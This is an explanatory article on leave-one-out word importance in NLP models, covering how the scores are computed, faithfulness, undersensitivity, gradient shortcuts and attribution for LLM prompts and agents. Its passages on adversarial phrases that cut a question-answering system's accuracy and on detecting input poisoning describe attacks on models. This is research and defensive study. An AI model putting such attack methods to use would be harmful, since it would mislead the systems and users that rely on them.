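# Leave-one-out word importance and when it fails to show that a model ignores an essential word

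## What word importance is meant to tell us about a model

Leave-one-out word importance is a method for explaining a single prediction by a model that processes text. It deletes one word of the input, runs the model on the rest, and records how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. It then restores the word and repeats the process with the next one. A word counts as important if deleting it lowers that confidence a lot. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) proposed this kind of erasure as a general way to interpret neural networks, whose internal numbers are hard to understand directly. One purpose was to analyze errors by finding the words that cause them.

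*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that had to find where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The model kept its answer and its confidence when the team's name was removed, so leave-one-out would not highlight the name. Whether anything went wrong, and with what, depends on what an importance score measures.

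### Finding an answer in a passage

The task is extractive reading comprehension, in which a model receives a passage and a question and answers by selecting a "span" of text from the passage. Much of the research uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) presented in *SQuAD*. It contains 107,785 questions and answers on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read one paragraph at a time, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. The instructions urged them to use their own words, and the website disabled copying and pasting to enforce this. In one example, the passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to recognize that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

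The workers wrote their questions while looking at the paragraph, so nearly every question is answered in it. That makes some shortcuts possible. For example, if a paragraph names only two places, a question that begins with "where" has few candidate answers, whatever its other words are.

Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built the model that Feng and colleagues later studied, the Document Reader of a system named DrQA. It turns each passage word *i* into a vector (a list of numbers) **p**ᵢ that reflects the word and its surroundings, and it condenses the whole question into one vector **q**, a weighted sum over the question's words. Two classifiers then compare each passage word with the question. One estimates how likely the answer is to start at that word, the other how likely it is to end there:

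P_start(i) ∝ exp(**p**ᵢ W_s **q**)  and  P_end(i) ∝ exp(**p**ᵢ W_e **q**),

where W_s and W_e are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. The model returns the span, ending at most 15 words after its first word, for which the start probability times the end probability is largest. With 0.9 for the start and 0.8 for the end, the product is 0.72.

The vector for each passage word also includes three yes-or-no features that record whether the word occurs in the question, exactly or in a closely related form. Chen and colleagues found these features extremely helpful. Deleting a question word therefore removes a term from the question vector and also turns off these features for any passage word that matched it.

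Confidence is the probability the model gives to its own answer. A model that selects spans produces two such probabilities, one for the start of the span and one for the end, and Feng and colleagues report both. They also warn that a neural network's confidence is a poor estimate of how uncertain its prediction is. The start probabilities within a passage add up to one, so a model of this design always has a best guess, even for a question that makes no sense. It can show low confidence only by spreading the probability over many words.

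### Attribution and importance maps

Leave-one-out is an attribution method, meaning that it scores each part of an input for its role in a prediction. Other attribution methods use gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector, or attention weights, the numbers many networks use to mix information from different words. Researchers usually present the scores as an importance map, or heatmap, which shows the input text with each word shaded by its score.

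Importance maps appeal mostly because they are quick to read, but different methods can produce quite different maps of the same prediction. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) shows six maps for one SQuAD question and its passage. Two put most of the weight on the answer span, another spreads it widely, and the paper's own method picks out named entities and the main verb. A reader deciding which map to believe will be tempted to choose the one that makes the most sense.

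### Why a sensible map may be wrong

That temptation confuses faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that the two be kept separate. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning that the model never used, which may be worse than no explanation.

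They also invent an explanation system to show how far the two can diverge. Its heatmaps highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with this system would do better at their task, since the nicer-looking heatmaps go with the correct answers, even though every heatmap is false. People can't detect this by looking, because anyone who could tell by eye whether a heatmap was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating a heatmap as a claim about which words mattered and testing that claim by changing the input.

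Something close to their invention has happened in practice, first with images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks that had random internal weights or had learned from randomly assigned labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods passed both checks in full. With most of the others, the map for a handwritten zero looked much the same whether the network had learned to recognise digits or could only guess. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of tasks confounded the comparison, so some of the results may reflect the tasks more than the methods. But their objection doesn't justify judging maps by eye, since they too regard evaluation beyond visual inspection as an unsolved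 problem.

For text, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured whether importance maps that are more faithful to the model also agree more with people. The study kept the fifth of the words that a map scored highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and checked whether this preserved the original prediction better than keeping the same number of random words. It then compared the results with the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for the right answer. Across three language models, the correlation between faithfulness and human agreement was below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one. In 18 of 56 English set-ups with deletion, the map's top words preserved the prediction less well than random words did. The maps came from attention and gradients, not from leave-one-out, and how they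 compared with random words sometimes changed when the other words were replaced instead of deleted.

The reverse case, in which a map looks odd but is right, matters more for finding faults. A classifier may have learned that some incidental word tends to go with a certain label in its training data. A faithful map would highlight that word, and would look wrong to anyone who expected the model to read as people do. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) treats showing developers such lexical shortcuts as a strong use for faithful maps. De Cao and colleagues make a similar point about model deficiencies in general, which they say are usually cases where the model does not behave like a human. Grading maps by their agreement with human annotators would therefore penalise a method for revealing these faults.

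An explanation that looks odd isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, a gradient map of a film review ranks "a" and "movie" above "gorgeous" and "seductive". In the cases like this that they examined, the odd choices never did better than random words.

### Unreasonable behaviour and undersensitivity

Faithfulness is a standard for explanations. A separate standard applies to the model and, unlike faithfulness, depends on human readers. A word is essential if a human reader could not tell what the question is asking without it. A model behaves unreasonably, in the sense used here, when it answers confidently even though essential words are missing or changed. This is true even if the answer matches the official one, because nothing left in the question can justify the model's confidence.

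Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, give an example in which they changed words in a question. The passage describes how Spanish forces attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, a model answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99, although the passage doesn't mention Oppenheimer.

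This is undersensitivity, where the prediction stays the same even though the meaning of the input has changed enough to require a different one. The more familiar fault is oversensitivity, where a small edit that preserves the meaning, such as a typo, a paraphrase or "Who's" for "Who is", changes the prediction. Undersensitivity is harder to notice because the prediction doesn't change, and the model still scores well on ordinary test questions, where no essential word is missing or wrong.

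One experiment can show both faults at once. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) reports the effect of adding misleading sentences to SQuAD passages. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", researchers added a sentence about Tanzania curbing corruption, and the model answered "corruption". Welbl and colleagues class such insertions with the tests of oversensitivity because the added sentence does not change the right answer. But the sentence misleads the model because the model gives too little weight to the difference between Kenya and Tanzania. In 75 of 100 failures that the researchers examined, the misleading sentence involved a changed name.

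A model's response is harder to judge when a word is missing from the question than when a word has been changed. The question about Oppenheimer is grammatical but has no answer in the passage. Welbl and colleagues' model could respond "no answer" because it had trained on SQuAD2.0, a later version of the dataset with more than 43,000 unanswerable questions. The original SQuAD did not include that option. People also would not normally write a question with a word missing, and Welbl and colleagues doubt that anyone can say how a model should respond to one.

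### What a low score on an essential word means

Suppose that deleting "Kenya" from the question about corruption leaves a model's answer and confidence unchanged. The leave-one-out score for "Kenya" is then close to zero. The score is accurate, since deleting the word hardly affects the model when the rest of the question is in place, so the method hasn't overlooked a word the model was relying on. But the score may not reveal that the model is neglecting a word any sensible reader would rely on.

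The map contains this information, but it is easy to miss because shading draws the eye to high scores. An essential word with a score near zero is left unshaded, just like "the" or "does", which a model can ignore without harm. To notice the problem, a reader has to decide beforehand which words are essential and then check whether any of them are unshaded. A reader who only checks whether the highlighted words seem reasonable may well be reassured.

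A model may use a word even if it can do without it, as De Cao and colleagues point out. Another word may carry the same information, so that either one can be removed without loss. Strictly, "neglect" means only that the model's confident answer does not depend on whether this word is present, given all the others.

### Leave-one-out today

Researchers still use the method, now often on the prompts of large language models, where they may delete a sentence or a whole document at a time. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) call it perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of importance, and try to reduce the computation it needs, since each deletion requires another run of the model. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) have the same aim in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They say the scores can be used to credit sources, trim material that contributes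 nothing, and detect some attempts to poison a model's input.

The method needs only a model's output probabilities, so it also works on some closed commercial systems. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, using yes-or-no questions about passages. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their output probabilities are not available. For a typical pair of models, one model's leaning between yes and no accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting single words in one model accounted for 17% of the variation in those effects in the other. Models that agree on an answer often differ in which words it depends on, so word importance measured in one model is weak evidence about another.

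Word importance is more complicated for a model that generates text than for one that selects a span from a passage. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a classifier has a single output to explain, whereas a generative model produces text one piece at a time and takes each piece back in as input. When a model translates "The dog is black" into French, the word "noir" depends on "black" in the prompt and also on the French words the model has just written. An importance score therefore means little until the analyst has specified which output it explains and which words may receive credit.

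Low scores can also affect the conclusions drawn in these newer uses. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) includes a procedure that sets the negative leave-one-out scores of prompt segments to zero, then calculates each segment's share of the total. A segment with less than an equal share gets a label meaning that the model mainly drew on what it already knew. If two segments state the same fact, each could score near zero because the other still supplies the fact when one is removed. Both would then get that label even if the model had learned the fact from the prompt.

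## Computing the scores

Leave-one-out starts with one run of the model on the complete input, which gives the model's prediction, *y*, and its probability. After each deletion, the analyst runs the model again and notes the new probability of the same *y*, even if the model now prefers a different answer. Feng and colleagues write the score of word *xᵢ* as

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where *x* is the full input, *x₋ᵢ* is the input without word *i*, and *f* gives the probability of *y*. An input of *n* words therefore takes *n* + 1 runs.

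Suppose a model reads a passage and answers the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" with "gravity", at a probability of 0.90. If removing "causes" lowers that probability to 0.60, "causes" scores 0.30. If removing "to" raises it to 0.92, "to" scores −0.02. Scoring all five words takes six runs on the same passage, one with the full question and one with each word removed. For a model that selects spans, the analyst has to score the start and end probabilities separately or combine them, for instance by multiplying.

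A negative score means the model is more confident in its answer without the word. Setting negative scores to zero, as the procedure in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* does, discards this information.

### The first scores for words

Researchers in language processing usually trace the method to Li and colleagues, who used a different measure. They took the negative log-probability of the correct label, S = −log P. This is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the correct label (0.01 at a probability of 0.99) and grows as the probability falls (0.69 at 0.50). The importance of a word is the relative change in S when the word disappears, averaged over the examples that contain it:

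I = average of [S(with the word) − S(without the word)] / S(with the word).

The formula as printed gives important words negative scores, because deleting an important word lowers the probability and so raises S. But the paper's tables show important words with positive scores, and in its text, a negative score means that removing the word helps the model. The tables evidently use the opposite order of subtraction, and the figures below follow them.

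Li and colleagues applied the measure to film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which have five labels from very negative to very positive. They compared three networks that read a sentence word by word: a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, which has gates that control what it retains, and a Bi-LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. The networks labelled 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% of sentences correctly. These were their highest-scoring words:

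| Network | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | pathetic (8.3) | dreadful (6.2) | brilliant (5.6) |
| LSTM | masterpiece (32) | dreadful (32) | sweetest (14) |
| Bi-LSTM | masterpiece (104) | sweetest (47) | dreadful (44) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the Bi-LSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words, and they suggest that the gates help it focus on them. But the measure depends heavily on how confident a network was to begin with. A score of 104 means that S became 105 times as large, which happens if the probability of the correct label falls from 0.99 to about 0.35. From 0.50, it would have to fall below 10⁻³¹. Very high scores are therefore possible only where the network was almost certain of the correct label, and the gap between the networks' scores may partly reflect differences in their confidence.

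The negative scores were meant for finding errors. They cannot go below −1, because S cannot go below zero. The lowest, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in a negative review that read "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing the word cut S by 90%, which would happen if, for example, the probability of the correct label rose from 0.10 to 0.79. Other words with negative scores were "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In each case the network seems to have reacted to the word's usual sentiment and missed its role in the sentence.

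This kind of error analysis requires the correct label, which an analyst doesn't have for new inputs. Feng and colleagues' formula uses the model's prediction instead. When the prediction is right, this doesn't change the sign of a score. When the prediction is wrong, a word that contributed to the error tends to have a negative score for the correct label and a positive score for the predicted label.

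Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction. Trying every combination is impractical, since a 20-word sentence has more than a million. Instead, they trained a second model to choose the words, rewarding it when the label changed and reducing the reward for each extra word removed. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, this model picked out phrases about the relevant aspect of the hotel, such as the rooms or the service.

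### Probability or log-probability

The choice of measure can change which of two words looks more important. For example, deleting one word might lower a model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.95, while deleting a word in another sentence lowers it from 0.50 to 0.46.

| Measure | 0.99 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fall in log-probability | 0.041 | 0.083 |
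| Relative rise in negative log-probability | 4.1 | 0.12 |

The two words tie on the first measure, the second word scores higher on the next, and the first word scores much higher on the measure that Li and colleagues used. This can only happen with words from different inputs or different models. Within one input, every deletion starts from the same confidence, so all three measures rank the words the same way. They differ only in how far apart the scores are, which affects the shading of an importance map. The choice of measure needs more care when an analyst averages a word's scores over many sentences or compares two models.

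For generated text, researchers mostly use log-probability, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words) and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.005. Liu and colleagues define the score of a piece of the prompt as how much the log-probability of the model's original response falls when that piece is removed.

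### Agreement with training examples

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, replace confidence with conformity, which measures how well the training data support a prediction. Neural networks can be very confident about inputs that contain no useful information, so a change in confidence may be a poor indicator of whether an important word is present. To compute conformity, they pass every training example through the trained network and store its representation at each layer. For a new text, they find the 75 stored examples with the most similar representations at each layer. Conformity is the share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class, and a word's score is the fall in conformity when the word is removed.

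Predicting from the neighbours instead of the usual output layer lowered an LSTM's accuracy on film reviews only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.6%. Conformity leave-one-out also produced sparser maps, highlighting an average of 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out. The sentences averaged 20.23 words, and a word counted as highlighted if its score was at least 5% of the sentence's total.

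The maps made with conformity also came closer to how people read. Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews that contained "great", replaced it with a word such as "impressive", and put "terribly" in front of it. In the 66 resulting examples, ordinary leave-one-out gave "terribly" an average rank of 1.68, where 1 is the most negative word in the sentence. With conformity, its average rank was 7.9.

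None of this shows that the conformity maps are more faithful. If the ordinary network does treat "terribly" as evidence against a positive review, the ordinary map should show that. Conformity scores explain a different classifier, which uses neighbours. They may also be sparse because conformity is a count, so deleting a word scores exactly zero if the mix of neighbours stays the same. Wallace and colleagues found that the method sometimes highlights nothing, for example when a review contains four separate expressions of approval.

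### What to delete

The deleted unit can range from a token to a whole document, and larger units need fewer runs. Liu and colleagues delete sentences from encyclopedia articles and paragraphs from research papers. But a question is usually a single sentence, so scores for whole sentences cannot show that a model ignores one word in it.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The method deletes one component of an agent's record at a time, such as a user's instruction or a tool call together with its result, and measures how much the average log-probability per token of the action the agent took falls. The paper compares each action's scores with root-cause annotations that a language model drafted and people reviewed.

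For unsafe actions in two of the three collections, leave-one-out ranked the annotated cause first about 60% of the time. Another method, which reveals the record step by step and scores each change, did so 35% and 31% of the time. For ordinary actions that served the user's task, leave-one-out did worse than the other method, at 37% compared with 62%. One possible reason is that an agent's later steps repeat what the user asked for, so deleting the original instruction has little effect on the score.

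### What to put in the gap

Deleting a word shortens the text and often makes it ungrammatical. An analyst can keep the word's place by replacing it with a vector of zeros or with a special token for padding, an unknown word or a hidden word. In a language model, the analyst can also leave the token in the text and stop the other positions from using it, which is how Liaw and colleagues implement removal.

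Another option is to fill the gap with plausible words. Some researchers prefer this because they doubt that a text with a missing word is a fair test. In input marginalization, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020, the language model BERT generates the replacements. The analyst runs the classifier on each version of the text and averages the results, giving more weight to likelier words. The score is the difference between the original prediction and this average.

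Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found no evidence that input marginalization works better than plain deletion. The original evidence for it came from a test that replaces the highest-scoring words and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. The test used BERT to choose the replacements, as input marginalization does. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result, but when they deleted the words instead, input marginalization fell from first to last among four methods and plain deletion came first. In each version, the top-ranked method altered the text in the same way as the test.

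They therefore used a test that removes the highest-scoring words from the training and test data, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. The better the map, the more accuracy should fall. When a tenth of the words were removed from film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for plain deletion and 76.2% for input marginalization, compared with 89.2% for random words. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant. They did not differ significantly in the other five comparisons, which removed more words or replaced them using BERT.

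Pham and colleagues give two reasons why the fill-ins didn't help. One is that deleting a single token leaves little damage to repair. It lowered the accuracy of their three classifiers by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points. The LIME method deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. With LIME, the fill-ins improved the maps in the retraining tests but didn't bring the maps closer to human annotations.

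A score can also be close to zero because of a flaw in the method, which can replace a word with itself. In a review that called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98 as the missing word, so the replacement was nearly always the original word. The score stayed close to zero even when Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's final layer. Such a score is reasonable as a measure of what a word adds to what its neighbours already imply, but it doesn't show whether the classifier uses the word. The problem is common, since BERT's first guess was the original word between 49% and 65% of the time.

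The same limitation applies to a recent method for models that generate text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) averages the response's probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each token by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. The score is the logarithm of the response's original probability divided by this average. If the original token has weight *w*, the average is at least *w* times the original probability, so the score cannot exceed −log *w*. A token to which the model assigns a 98% probability can score at most about 0.02, however much the response depends on it.

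### The gradient approximation

A model's gradient gives an estimate of all the scores at once. The model represents each word as a vector **v**ᵢ, called its embedding, and the estimate is the product of this vector and the gradient with respect to it:

g(xᵢ | x) ≈ **v**ᵢ · ∂f/∂**v**ᵢ.

Wallace and colleagues explain this as treating the model as a straight line. The gradient is the slope at the actual input, and multiplying it by the word's embedding extends the line to the point where the word's vector is zero. This takes one forward pass to compute the prediction and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many words there are. It approximates the effect of replacing the word's vector with zeros, rather than deleting the word and closing the gap.

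Feng and colleagues used the approximation in all their experiments and report that it picked out the same words for removal as actual deletion did. But they were removing the least important words, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the approximation is accurate for important ones. A network's confidence flattens out as it approaches 1, so a slope measured there can be misleading.

For example, suppose a classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and one word contributes all of z = 5. The confidence is 0.993. Without the word, z is zero and the confidence is 0.5, so the true score is 0.49, but the gradient estimate is 0.03. Liaw and colleagues also warn that such linear estimates may understate the effect of a deletion.

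Researchers still use the approximation when speed matters most. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), for example, applies it at individual layers to decide which tokens to cut from a model's written reasoning.

Inside a single attention layer, a formula gives the effect of a deletion without approximation. The layer's output **o** is an average of the tokens' value vectors, with attention weights that add up to one. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) computes what happens when token *i*, with weight *a* and value **v**, disappears and the other weights grow to fill its share. The output changes by

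a / (1 − a) × (**o** − **v**).

The change is therefore small if the token has little weight or if its value is close to the layer's output. The paper uses the size of this change to choose which tokens a model can drop from its memory. But it measures the change at only one layer, and later layers may amplify or cancel it before the model answers.

### Long prompts

Doubling the number of sentences in a prompt roughly quadruples the computation leave-one-out needs, because there are twice as many sentences to delete and each run has about twice as much text to process. Liu and colleagues combine several ways to reduce this computation.

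The first way to save computation is to reuse earlier calculations. Most language models process text from left to right, so deleting the tenth sentence doesn't affect the model's calculations for the first nine. Storing those calculations saves about half the computation in theory, and made the process about 1.6 times as fast in practice. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.

Another is to score larger units first. With a document of ten paragraphs, the analyst can delete each paragraph in turn, then test individual sentences only in the two paragraphs with the highest scores. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97.

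The largest speedup comes from computing the scores with a smaller model. The large model generates the response, and a smaller one from the same family measures how much less likely that response becomes after each deletion. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation with its own scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. Together, these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast in some cases.

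Chlenski and colleagues found less agreement between models than those correlations suggest, with word scores in one model explaining only about 17% of the variation in another's. The difference may be because Liu and colleagues compared models from one family and deleted whole sentences. In their data, a few sentences usually matter far more than the rest, and any competent model is likely to identify those. Their results don't justify using a small model to find out which words a large one ignores.

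In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) train a simple predictor to estimate leave-one-out scores from a model's attention weights. They work with language models that pick from a fixed set of answers without writing any text first. The predictor learns from the leave-one-out scores for about 45,000 questions and then needs no extra runs of the model. It adds 2% to 7% to the time a decision takes, whereas computing the actual leave-one-out scores takes 33 to 36 times as long as their method.

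On 20 of 24 models, the predictor was also more likely than real leave-one-out to rank first a passage that human annotators had marked as evidence. It did better, for instance, when the evidence appeared twice or when the model could answer without the document. In these cases the low leave-one-out scores are accurate, because the model doesn't depend on the passage. Cheng and colleagues say they want to find evidence relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model. A tool with that aim could highlight a passage that the model ignored, so it would be a poor choice for detecting what a model ignores.

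### Estimating every score from a few runs

Except for reusing stored calculations, these shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw and colleagues prove one for their method, provided the model is "stable". They give each token a weight from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), so that removal is gradual. The model's output is then a smooth function of these weights, which they expand as a Taylor series around the full prompt. The first-order terms are the gradient. Higher-order terms describe how a token's effect changes as it is removed and how tokens affect the output in combination. The model is stable if these terms shrink quickly as the order increases. The main theorem requires the overall size of the terms of order *r* to be below some constant divided by 4ʳ.

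If so, the first few orders are enough. The algorithm estimates them by varying all the weights at once in random directions, then does the actual deletion for the few tokens whose estimates seem least reliable. It needs a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε to estimate every score to within an error proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 215 times a constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary one because it also computes gradients and higher derivatives, and the algorithm requires access to the model's internals.

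In a small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, 12 short passages on unrelated subjects and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. The seventh passage, the only one that contained the answer, had the largest gradient, so they computed its score exactly and estimated the other 11 from eight random directions. They repeated the trial 128 times. The terms shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires.

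They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that with 12 passages, deleting each one may be faster. They measured the shrinking terms only with the seventh passage in place, so the result doesn't show that the model is stable when the passage it most depends on starts to disappear.

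## The Broncos question and the word the map leaves unmarked

The passage in Feng and colleagues' example describes how two American football teams prepared for the Super Bowl. The Panthers used San Jose State's practice facility and stayed at the San Jose Marriott. The Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. Asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the DrQA model correctly answers "Stanford University", with a probability of 0.90 for the start of the span and 0.89 for the end.

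Without "Broncos", the question no longer specifies a team, and a reader has no good way to choose between Stanford and San Jose State. The model still answers "Stanford University". Its start probability rises to 0.92 and its end probability falls to 0.88. The product of the two, which DrQA uses to choose a span, rises from 0.801 to 0.810, so "Broncos" has a leave-one-out score of −0.009. The published probabilities have only two decimals, so the true score could be between about −0.03 and 0.01, and its sign is uncertain.

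Suppose instead that a model needed the team's name and, without it, divided its probability evenly between the two practice sites. The start and end probabilities for "Stanford University" would each be about 0.5, so their product would be about 0.25, and "Broncos" would score about 0.55.

Feng and colleagues then kept removing the least important word, a process they call input reduction. The scores below are calculated from the probabilities they reported at each step.

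| Word removed | Question after removal | Start, end | Product | Score of removed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.801 | |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.810 | −0.009 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.009 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.819 | −0.018 |
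| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.846 | −0.027 |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.837 | 0.009 |
| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.637 |

Only the score for "Broncos" comes from the original question, since the others come from questions that had already lost at least one word. Feng and colleagues don't report scores for the words that stayed in, so their figures are not enough to draw the full importance map. They do say that "Broncos" was the least important word in the original question according to the gradient approximation, below even "the" and "for".

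They also say that the model's confidence stays high throughout, but the last row contradicts this. Removing "Where" leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the product to 0.20, so the model evidently responds to "Where", at least when little else is left. Its confidence should have been this low once "Broncos" was removed, but it falls this far only after "Where" is removed.

The passage's wording may explain why the model favours Stanford. It says the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford, whereas the Panthers "used" a facility. A model that looks for a place after "practiced at" would find the right answer without the team's name. The published numbers are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

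### Whose failure it is

Leave-one-out would not highlight "Broncos". Feng and colleagues call this "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself". They add that the missing highlight can expose the problem, but that leave-one-out misses similar problems that appear only after several words are removed.

Whether a near-zero score for "Broncos" counts against the model depends on the passage. If the passage had mentioned only the Broncos, their name would have added little to the question, and the low score wouldn't have indicated a fault. Another of Feng and colleagues' examples is close to this case. The question asks whom the Broncos defeated in the AFC Championship game, and the passage describes two games, both won by the Broncos. A reader could work out the answer without "Broncos" but not without the name of the game. An analyst therefore needs to read the passage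 as well as the question to tell which words are essential.

The map exposes the problem only to a reader who has noticed that the passage describes two teams and who checks whether the map shades the team name that distinguishes them. Other readers would find the shading on "Where" and "practice" sensible.

### Integrated gradients

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked for neglected words and then tried to exploit them. They studied three systems that answered questions about images, tables and passages. They scored words using integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017).

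The method compares the input *x* with an uninformative baseline *x′*. Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as the baseline and left the image, table or passage in place. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

score of *i* = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where *F* is the probability of the answer, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full input. Since each word is a vector, its score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in that vector. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

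Integrated gradients scores add up to *F*(x) − *F*(x′), the difference between the model's confidence with the question and without it. Leave-one-out scores have no such fixed total. Integrated gradients also avoid the error in the simple gradient approximation when confidence is near 1. In the earlier example of a classifier that relies on a single word, they would give the true score of 0.49 instead of 0.03.

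Integrated gradients and leave-one-out can disagree when the input has several words. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input and nothing to the second, because the first is smaller all along the line from the baseline to the inputs. But setting either input to zero would reduce the output to zero, so leave-one-out would give both a score of 1. Deleting a word with a low integrated-gradients score may therefore still change the output, so Mudrakarta and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about leave-one-out.

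### From low scores to wrong answers

The image system chooses among 3,000 common answers and gets 61.1% of validation questions right. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building are, it correctly answers "very". The scores suggested that it relied on only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks". It still answered "very" when Mudrakarta and colleagues asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

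To see how widespread this was, they ranked words by how often each had the highest score in a question. They then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy. Much of that accuracy comes from the image alone, since the system kept 44.3% with no question at all.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also replaced the subject of each question with an irrelevant word, such as "childhood" or "tweet". On average, 75.6% of the originally correct answers stayed the same. They chose replacements that consistently received low scores, so words with more influence on the system might have changed more answers.

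The largest drops in accuracy came from adding words. Mudrakarta and colleagues put phrases made of high-scoring generic words, such as "in not many words", in front of the questions. Each of three such phrases reduced accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%, and the three combined reduced it to 19%. Phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", reduced accuracy much less, to 46.9% when combined. This is good evidence that the scores reflect how the system behaves. But giving too much weight to filler words is a different fault from giving too little weight to essential ones.

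The table system, Neural Programmer, answers a question by selecting a series of operations, such as taking the first row or the largest value. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it took the first row, which was correct only because the table listed nations in order of gold medals. For this choice, "gold" scored 0.98 and "most" scored −0.62. Although "most" is essential to the question, it counted against the operation the system chose, so its negative score pointed to the fault in this case. On a version of the dataset with altered tables, the system's accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

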